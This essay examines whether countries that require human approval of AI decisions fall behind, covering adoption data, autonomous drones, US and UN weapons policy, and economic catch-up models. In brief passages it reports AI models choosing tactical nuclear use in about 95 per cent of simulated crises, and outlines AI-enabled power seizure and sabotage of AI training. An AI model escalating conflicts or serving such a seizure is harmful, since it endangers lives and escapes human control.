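If restrictions held countries back badly, we might expect people in strict countries to use less AI. In January 2026, Microsoft published estimates of the share of working-age people in each country who had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The table lists some of these estimates alongside each country's general rule on automated decisions at that time.

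| Country | General rule on serious automated decisions, late 2025 | Share who used generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | People can object and ask for human review; government bodies exempt | 64% |
| Singapore | None | 61% |
| France | GDPR Article 22 | 44% |
| Britain | Its own version of Article 22, not yet loosened | 39% |
| United States | None at federal level | 28% |
| China | People can demand an explanation and refuse | 16% |

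The two countries that lead in AI adoption are permissive, but France was well ahead of the United States despite a much stricter rule. The Dubai Media Office reported in September 2026 that the UAE ranked first in the world for AI adoption. The UAE led Microsoft's table before it announced its plan for government agents, so the plan can't be the reason for its lead.

Surveys of companies don't show a simple pattern either. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The US Census Bureau's figure for American companies was about 18 per cent around the end of that year, but it includes much smaller firms, which tend to use less AI. Within the EU, the share ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5 per cent in Romania, although Article 22 applies in both countries. Whatever causes that difference could easily hide the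 effect of a stricter or looser rule.

Income, education, internet access and the number of large companies all affect how much AI a country uses. Rich countries with capable governments also tend to write more rules, so strict rules and heavy use can appear together even if the rules discourage use. Widespread use can also lead to scandals that prompt new laws. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so they can't have reduced use much in 2025, although some companies may have held back in anticipation.

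Microsoft estimated its figures from data on the use of its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so they are probably less reliable for China than for France. They also count anyone who used a chatbot, however trivial the task, so they don't measure how many decisions a country delegates to AI.

A fairer test became possible only in February 2026, when Britain changed a rule it had largely shared with the EU. Economists could compare how quickly British and Irish lenders decide on loans before and after that date, and how many decisions people successfully contest. They would have to allow for everything else that changed in Britain at the same time, but because the lenders use much the same software, the comparison would at least measure a difference in autonomy.

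## Is war the place where limits fail first?

A warship under attack may have less than a minute to respond, whereas a hospital loses little if a doctor spends ten minutes approving an operation. A missile skimming the sea comes over the horizon roughly 25 kilometres away, and at three times the speed of sound it arrives in about 25 seconds. If fifty cheap drones arrive over two minutes, an officer who has to approve every shot gets 2.4 seconds per drone. Navies have therefore for decades used defensive guns that can fire automatically, such as the American Phalanx.

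In war, an enemy can cut a drone off from its human reviewer by jamming the radio link, and a drone that needs instructions until the last second will then usually miss. Offices don't have this problem, though a slow reviewer can delay a benefits claim.

Nobody can also make both sides in a war follow the same rule, as a court can with two banks in one country. The laws of war apply to every army, but trials come years after the fighting, if they come at all. An army that waits for human approval before its AI acts may therefore be fighting one that doesn't.

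### Drones that finish the flight themselves

Most of the published evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns small drones that a pilot steers through a camera. Some carry software that can steer the last stretch of the flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course even if its link to the pilot fails.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave the most widely quoted figures in a March 2025 report. She wrote that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so that a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her report drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and developers, not on a controlled trial. The figures may overstate the benefit, because crews may save drones with this guidance for clear days and easy targets,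 and manufacturers have an interest in quoting good results.

Other estimates of ordinary drones' success rates are higher. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian drones of this type reached their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew them, counted hits on 43 per cent of his team's sorties, or 20 to 30 per cent if he included missions the team had to turn down before take-off.

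The size of the improvement depends heavily on the hit rate without guidance. If that rate is 15 per cent, a crew uses an average of 6.7 drones per hit, and if it is 40 per cent, the crew uses 2.5. With guidance, at a hit rate of 75 per cent, the crew uses 1.3. Guidance therefore makes each drone about two to five times as useful, if Bondar's figure for guided drones is right. Even a doubling would matter a great deal to an army short of pilots.

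The pilot still makes most of the targeting decision, choosing what to attack and handing over only the steering, but may lose the chance to change their mind. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, and a pilot without a link can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. Countries could require a person to choose every target and still keep nearly all of the gain from this software. If they also required that a person be able to stop the attack until impact, they would lose that gain whenever the enemy jammed the link.

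Armies can also avoid jamming without AI. Since 2024 Russia, and then Ukraine, have flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's signals and can't be jammed by radio. The fibre adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags. But it gives an army part of the advantage of guidance software while a pilot stays in control to the end. This is an exception to premise 2, that a restrictive country can't get the advantage another way.

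Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Campaigners say armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bondar's hit rates are for guidance towards a target that a person has picked, so they don't measure how much an army gains by letting software pick the target.

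### American policy

The United States has no general rule that a person must approve each attack. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could satisfy that by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive also requires realistic testing.

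In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on becoming an "AI-first" force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That reading may be too strong, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established policy that summer.

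Then on 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Trump wrote that competitors were using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum calls for faster adoption but also for systems that people can control. It defines control as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, both of which an army can do after a weapon has fired.

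Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make human judgment a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or shut it down, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how targets were selected. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft doesn't specify what human judgment would involve. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

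The government has been less tolerant of restrictions that come from companies. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he soon signed a deal with OpenAI. The June memorandum then required that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on.

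Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. It should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Despite the name, its stated mission is mostly to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, many of which pilots can fly by remote control. But large numbers do create pressure for autonomy, because if every drone needs its own pilot, an army can't fly more drones at once than it has pilots.

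### China, Russia and the UN talks

China said at UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and had to keep learning in ways people didn't expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones and acceptable ones that stay under human control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

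Russia has long argued that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told the UN in May 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". In early 2026, China, Russia, the United States and Israel declined to sign a declaration at a summit in Spain on responsible military AI.

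The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, pressed for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week of talks in Geneva. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

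Stanciuc reports that the conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument that may or may not be binding. A group of government experts will report in 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The states that wanted strict rules softened their position in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

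A treaty would have to define what it covered, but people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Governments that favour human involvement also disagree on the standard. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website.

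### Has anyone given up a human approval rule?

None of these three powers had a rule that a person must approve every attack, so none has abandoned one. The nearest case is the American requirement for human judgment, which the Pentagon has been under orders to revise, with foreign competition as part of the stated reason. The Congressional Research Service reports an older version of the same argument, that the United States may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do. Both versions call for imitating rivals under threat, although the threat is mostly a forecast. On nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst, Washington has been moving towards a firmer rule.

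Requirements for human approval can also weaken without anyone repealing them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the account and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

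An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is formally in control, like the Polish job-centre clerks who almost never changed the software's result. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon. That would at least put the system that suggests targets under the same policy as the drone that hits them.

Practice may also fall short of written policy. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a congressional watchdog found some of the Pentagon's AI projects don't closely follow its own guidelines. So military limits are probably failing first in the ordinary sense that people are too hurried to apply them.

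### How fast do armies change?

Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argue that the most important technologies change armies slowly. They mean general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which have uses all over the economy. These affect nearly everything an army does, whereas a narrower invention such as the aircraft carrier adds one new capability. But the effect comes only after a long delay, and much of it comes through civilian industry. An army that adopts such technologies late may therefore not be beaten as quickly as Dafoe's theory that competition forces societies to adopt useful technology might suggest.

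Electricity is their main example. Navies could install searchlights soon after engineers had made them practical, but most of electricity's eventual effect on war was indirect. For example, the air forces of the Second World War needed aluminium for their aircraft, and smelting it takes enormous amounts of electricity. A country with few power stations was therefore at a disadvantage in the air, however many electrical devices its military bought.

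If AI follows this pattern, a restrictive country's civilian rules may affect its military strength more than its rules on weapons do. A country that required human approval for lethal attacks but let AI run its factories, design its equipment and manage its supplies might lose very little. A country that restricted AI in industry but not in weapons could have highly autonomous drones but be unable to build enough of them. The delay would also give governments time to notice that a limit was hurting them and change it.

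Ukraine is only partly an exception. Its engineers have changed drones within weeks because a guidance module can be added to a design that already works. Reorganising an army around machines that choose their own targets would take much longer. But AI may help armies redesign themselves, so the delay will probably be shorter than it was for electricity, perhaps much shorter.

### What war lacks

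Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, raised a different doubt in a 2022 article in *International Security*. They describe AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions. A prediction helps with a decision only if it rests on good data and someone has judged which outcomes are worth having. Businesses often have both. An online shop, for example, records millions of similar purchases and wants to sell more.

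A war gives AI few comparable cases to learn from, and the enemy tries to make the data misleading. Soldiers can disguise a tank, leave decoys in a field or change their habits once they learn what the software detects. A commander's goals can also conflict. He may want to destroy a bridge today but need it next week, or want to defeat an enemy's army without frightening its government into using nuclear weapons. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to take over well-defined military work, such as maintenance and supply, while making human judgment more important in command.

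The shortage of past wars to learn from is less of an obstacle than it was, because AI models in 2026 can handle unfamiliar problems that nobody prepared data for. The argument's point about goals holds up better, since a more capable system still needs someone to decide what a bridge is worth. An enemy can also use AI to deceive. The argument is weakest for missile defence, where the goal is obvious, there is very little time to act, and armies first delegated decisions.

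### Mistakes cost the side that delegates

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes both incidents in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot system misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the battery's crew, with seconds to decide, approved the shot. The battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode and fired once its launchers were ready, before anyone had a chance to stop it.

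Gallego (2026), an American senator, warned Hegseth in a June letter that such accidents could do harm beyond the lives lost. A country might stop letting American forces use its bases or airspace if an American weapon accidentally killed its civilians. Gallego added that an enemy could provoke an accident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. The United States depends heavily on bases abroad, so one bad accident could outweigh the gain from a faster drone.

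A mistake can also start or widen a war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, though another officer might have passed it on.

Current models may not be as cautious as he was. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading AI models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. The games had no real casualties, and a government would test and instruct a real system differently, so the figure is a poor estimate of what would happen in a crisis. It is still a good reason to want a person involved before a crisis starts.

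These drawbacks reduce the advantage assumed in premise 1 but don't eliminate it. This is because an army that is losing may accept a high risk of accidents, though a country at peace has much less reason to.

### Is a laggard really exposed?

Since 1945 few states have been destroyed by force, whatever their technology, but a country that fears its neighbour won't want to rely on a low average risk. It can try to protect itself with nuclear weapons, allies or the ability to disrupt a rival's AI.

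Nuclear weapons can protect a very backward state. North Korea is poor and technologically isolated, yet any invader would have to consider the loss of a city. The protection lasts only while some of the weapons would survive a surprise attack. Suppose a state has 20 hidden launchers and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one survives is

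$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

If better sensors and AI raised the enemy's chance to 99 per cent, the chance of any survivor would fall to about 18 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could cause such a change by locating mobile launchers or making submarines visible. So a restrictive nuclear power has more to fear from a rival that gets better at finding its launchers and submarines than from one that lets its drones choose targets. It can respond with more launchers and better concealment without giving up human approval.

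Nuclear weapons are less effective at deterring limited attacks. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. In any case, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Most other countries that feel threatened rely on allies. An ally with autonomous weapons can defend a country that refuses to build them, but the country then benefits from the practice it rejects, and it is protected only if the ally comes to its defence. The ally may also want common equipment and rules. The Cove describes Australia's position at the UN as permissive in form and aligned with AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States, and notes that Australia did not join the 42 states calling for meaningful human control. A country that hosts American bases also has some influence, because it can make its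 consent depend on how American weapons are used there.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a third kind of protection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a state that raced for a decisive lead in AI to frighten its rivals, because it might either lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, with anything from covert interference in a model's training to a missile strike on a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

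A country that lags in AI could benefit from such a stand-off, since breaking a data centre is easier than building a better one. But the threat applies only to a bid for dominance. It would not stop a rival from growing steadily richer or better armed by delegating ordinary work to AI, and a small country without serious cyber forces or long-range missiles would have to rely on others to carry it out.

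Timing is the most serious difficulty. Retaliation follows a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when nobody outside the project can be sure how close it is. If autonomous research compressed ten years of progress into one, as Hendrycks and colleagues think possible, a rival would make two and a half years of progress at the old pace while a government spent three months confirming its suspicions. But a government that acted on early signs might bomb an ordinary commercial data centre and start the war it was trying to avoid.

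Sabotage can also drive a project into secrecy. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit far more people and money to a secret effort to build a bomb.

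## Would the gap keep widening, or could followers copy?

A country that nobody is likely to invade can still fall behind economically, and how much that matters depends on whether the gap ever stops growing. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one grows at 2 per cent a year and the other at 3 per cent. After 25 years the faster one is about 1.3 times as rich. If the faster one grows at 10 per cent instead, it is about 6.6 times as rich. Voters might put up indefinitely with a stable gap that left them at, say, two-thirds of their neighbours' income, but probably not with one that kept widening until their neighbours were ten and then twenty times as rich.

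Copying can let a country that has fallen behind grow as fast as the leaders, though still at a lower level, because it has more foreign inventions to learn from. Copying also casts doubt on premise 2, since a restrictive country could get some of the benefits of delegation by copying what permissive countries discover.

### How followers keep up

*Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2017) models copying between countries that reward entrepreneurs differently. In a "cutthroat" country, entrepreneurs who succeed earn far more than those who fail, so they work hard at inventing things. A "cuddly" country gives both the same income, which protects people from bad luck but produces fewer inventions. Every country also learns from the technology frontier, which in the main version of the model is the leading country's technology.

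If *N* is the level of technology at the frontier and *N<sub>j</sub>* the level in country *j*, then technology in country *j* grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot N_j}{N_j}=g_j\left(\frac{N}{N_j}\right)^{\phi}$$

Here *g<sub>j</sub>* reflects how much the country's own entrepreneurs innovate, and φ how much it gains from being behind. The leader is at the frontier, so the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the leader grows at its own rate of innovation. A follower that innovates less falls behind at first. As it does, the fraction rises and copying adds more to its growth, until it is growing as fast as the leader. From then on its technology, and in this model its income, stays at a fixed fraction of the leader's:

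$$\frac{N_j}{N}=\left(\frac{g_o}{g_c}\right)^{1/\phi}$$

where *g<sub>o</sub>* is the follower's rate of innovation and *g<sub>c</sub>* the leader's.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated these quantities from the incomes of 20 rich countries between 1970 and 2005. They treated the United States as the leader, growing at 2.1 per cent a year. They put the followers' rate of innovation at 82 per cent of the American rate and φ at 0.51, so followers end up with about 68 per cent of American income. A follower as rich as the United States would grow at 1.7 per cent a year. At 80 per cent of American income it would grow at 1.9 per cent, and at 68 per cent it would match the American rate.

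The estimate of φ is rough, and its margin of error alone would put followers anywhere from a little over a third to nearly four-fifths of American income. The gap also opens very slowly. With the central estimates, a follower that started level with the leader would still have 92 per cent of the leader's income after 25 years and 78 per cent after a century. For several generations, a gap that eventually stops widening would therefore look just like one that keeps widening.

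### Why can't every country follow?

In the model, people in the poorer country may be better off, because they grow richer as fast as people in the leading country and face less risk of failure. This holds only if the follower starts fairly close behind. A country far behind does better to reward success heavily until it has nearly caught up, and less heavily afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that South Korea and Taiwan did something like this when they built up social insurance after decades of rapid growth.

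If a follower relaxes, its income falls relative to the leader's, but the frontier keeps advancing. If the leader relaxes, the frontier slows for every country, including the leader. With their estimates, world growth would drop from 2.1 to about 1.7 per cent a year. The leader therefore prefers to go on leading, even though it would like the followers' comforts. *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*, the 2012 working paper, concludes that not every country can be.

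Either of two similar countries could end up as the leader. If one has a labour movement strong enough to rule out very unequal rewards, it can't lead, so the other has to. People in the country with the strong labour movement then get both equality and growth, while failed entrepreneurs in the leading country lose out.

Medicines are the main real example. When Acemoglu and colleagues wrote, most rich countries controlled drug prices and the United States largely did not. Brand-name drugs cost about 24 per cent less on Canadian pharmacies' websites than on American ones. American drug companies spent 21.8 per cent of their sales on research in 2006, against 10.4 per cent in Germany and 8.7 per cent in France, though British companies were an exception at 23.1 per cent. Canadians and Germans still got the drugs, but companies tended to launch new ones later where they expected lower prices.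 The United States may also become less willing to accept this arrangement. Its government has since begun to negotiate some drug prices, and President Trump has demanded that Americans pay no more than people in other rich countries.

Gentler countries may not be following. *Are the Nordic Countries Really Less Innovative Than the US?*, Maliranta, Määttänen and Vihriälä's reply to the working paper, counts inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2008 Sweden had about 88 of these per million people, Finland 64, Denmark 61 and the United States 49. They suggest that a good safety net may encourage people to take risks, and that Nordic countries make better use of their people's talents. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that insurance against failure can encourage innovation, and call their own ideas speculative.

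### From rewards to AI limits

None of this research is about AI, so applying Acemoglu and colleagues' model to a restrictive country is our own inference. It assumes that limits on AI autonomy work as weak rewards do, by slowing the country's own innovation while leaving it free to use everyone else's.

The assumption about innovation is reasonable if AI agents come to do much of the world's research, because a country that makes them wait for approval will discover less. The size of the slowdown then matters a great deal. The table uses their formula to show a follower's long-run income as a share of the leader's.

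| Follower's rate of innovation, relative to the leader's | Copying helps little (φ = 0.25) | Copying helps as estimated (φ = 0.51) | Copying helps a lot (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 45% | 68% | 82% |
| 50% | 6% | 26% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 7% | 25% |

An income gap can therefore be ruinous even if it stops widening. A country with a quarter of the leader's rate of innovation would eventually grow as fast as the leader, but with a fifteenth of its income. Nobody knows which row of the table would apply to a country with a human approval rule.

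The gap also opens much sooner when the leader grows faster. A country that starts level with the leader and innovates half as fast, with φ at 0.51, still has 78 per cent of the leader's income after 25 years if the leader grows at 2.1 per cent a year. If the leader grows at 10 per cent, it has 42 per cent. The long-run gap is the same in both cases, but the government has less time to change its mind when the leader grows faster.

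A follower also has to do some innovating of its own to grow. In the equation, copying multiplies a country's own effort, so a country that makes no effort doesn't grow, however much there is to copy. This is realistic, since somebody has to adapt foreign processes to local factories and laws.

### Could a large economy simply run away?

Davidson considers a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. Rich economies have mostly doubled in size about every 30 years. If two countries both keep doing that, their relative size stays the same. But once AI and robots can do all the work people do, a country can use its output to build more of them, and they can then produce the output to build still more. Davidson thinks growth would then keep accelerating, although he notes that most economists don't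 expect AI to speed up growth very much.

He illustrates the idea with an economy whose output after *t* years is

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is its initial size and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is *k* times its current size, so larger economies grow faster. With *k* at 0.01, two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1 develop like this:

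| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 45 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11.0 |

At the start, the larger economy grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent. By year 40 the rates are 10 and 1.7 per cent. In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only apply before physical limits slow growth.

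Limits on AI autonomy, which Davidson doesn't discuss here, would fit into the equation as a smaller *k*, because a country that requires approval gets less work from each new machine. Suppose two economies start at size 1, and human approval rules cut *k* from 0.01 to 0.005 in one of them. After 40 years, the permissive economy is only a third larger. After 80 years, it is three times as large, and the ratio is rising fast.

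Unlike the equation for copying, this one assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. It also implies that small countries should already be growing more slowly than large ones. Denmark is rich despite having a tiny economy, because it trades with other countries and uses their inventions. Davidson knows this, and spends most of the essay on objections.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

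Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy than several, so the size of the trading bloc matters most. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to pull ahead alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull ahead. He thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise to about 73 per cent. America and its allies together already have more than half.

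Belonging to a large bloc could therefore matter more to a restrictive country than its own size. Belgium can't generate runaway growth alone, whatever its AI policy, but it could share in the growth of a bloc that lets it trade.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on work done in many other countries. A leader that cut off trade would have to recreate all this, and Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its old level everywhere. He thinks a leader might accept that, because it would soon recover. If output doubled every year, it would regain its old level in about 19 months, but at 3 per cent growth it would need 37 years. So only an economy that was already growing extraordinarily fast could tolerate the loss. Davidson expects a leader to withdraw from trade gradually, if it does so at all.

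He takes copying more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States. Just by announcing its o1 model, OpenAI made similar systems easier to build. Other companies can train their models on the output of any model they can pay to use. Spies steal designs, and engineers take apart any robot or phone they can buy.

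The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their systems abroad. Davidson describes AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that make Americans richer.

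Davidson therefore thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading to other countries. That might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to control the economy, or if a bloc of allies tried to leave authoritarian rivals behind. Otherwise he expects a lot of technology to spread, though he calls this the part of the essay he is least sure of.

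A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson imagines a country that is far ahead capturing much of the rest. Followers could then copy every machine and still be poor, because they would have far less energy to run them. This prospect is remote, but it means that even a fairly short delay could leave a country permanently behind.

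### A second Great Divergence?

In January 2026, President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which examines whether AI will separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. Historians call that earlier separation the Great Divergence.

Forecasts of how much AI will enlarge economies differ hugely. Acemoglu expected AI to make the American economy 0.9 to 1.6 per cent larger over ten years. Goldman Sachs expected a 7 per cent gain worldwide over the same period, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimated 20 to 45 per cent for the United States. Even the highest estimate is a one-off increase, but it would leave a country that got no benefit about 31 per cent behind after ten years. Such a country would fall behind faster than Austria or Russia fell behind Britain in the nineteenth century.

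These forecasts compare an economy that has AI with one that doesn't, so a country that uses AI with human approval should lose only part of the difference. They also assume that AI replaces people in only some tasks. For AI that could do everything, the report cites a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, in which the economy grows by 45 per cent a year and is about 41 times as large after ten years. The Council sets this case aside as outside its scope, but the difference between a level gap and a growth gap matters most here.

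The Council also documents the United States' lead in AI investment and computing capacity. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese ones $9 billion, although China's government was also spending heavily. In May 2025 the United States had about 74 per cent of the AI computing capacity in a dataset that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Yet the best models were much closer together. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months. A country can apparently get quite close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leader's spending, as we would expect if copying works well.

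The report has an obvious political purpose. It ends with a long list of the president's policies, including deregulation, and presents them as the way to keep America dominant. In its one comparison of actual growth, members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year between late 2022 and late 2025, while the G7 countries grew by 1.1 per cent. The comparison is unconvincing because the United States and Japan belong to both groups, and the partnership began only in December 2025, after the period measured. The report shows that AI investment is very unequal, but not that AI has begun to make national incomes diverge.

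### How quickly do models spread?

Open-weight models are the easiest for other countries to copy, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

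The lag hasn't clearly grown or shrunk over the past two years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Raschka doesn't count unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the kind of work. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a general lag of about four months but finds a larger difference in professional work, where evaluators would prefer the best closed model's output to the best open one's about 63 per cent of the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. Its survey of developers also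 found that projects using open models are 12 percentage points less likely to reach everyday operation, mainly because the tools around them are worse.

A short delay does little harm when growth is slow. If a follower is always one year behind, the leader is 3 per cent richer when the frontier grows at 3 per cent a year, and 30 per cent richer when it grows at 30 per cent. With a ten-year delay, the leader would be about 1.3 times as rich as the follower in the slow case and 14 times as rich in the fast one. So if AI accelerates growth, the gap widens even if followers copy everything after the same delay as before. It stops widening once growth settles at its new rate.

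Ten years is plausible even though models spread in three months, because downloading a model is only the start of using it. Comin and Mestieri found that incomes diverged in the twentieth century because countries used the same technologies with different intensity, which suggests that the slow part comes after a technology arrives. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of generative AI use in 2024, partly because many people there have no reliable electricity. A rule requiring human approval could slow intensive use in a rich country too, even if its companies had every model on its release day.

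### Cheaper AI helps followers, up to a point

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives the example of a difficult science exam. In January 2025, getting three-quarters of the answers right cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

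A country that waits a year can therefore buy last year's best performance for about a thirteenth of the price. Followers need far less money and computing power to reach the same point, so it is much harder for a leader to keep AI to itself.

But human reviewers don't get cheaper. Suppose AI work on a decision costs $13 and a review costs $15. A restrictive country pays $28 and a permissive one $13. A year later, the AI work costs $1, so they pay $16 and $1. The restrictive country pays less than before, but its costs have gone from about twice its rival's to 16 times. That difference would matter to companies that compete on price for millions of small decisions.

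### Who controls the supply?

Chip export controls are the closest thing so far to the effort Davidson describes. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. The controls haven't kept China's best public models more than a few months behind, though the lag might have been shorter without them.

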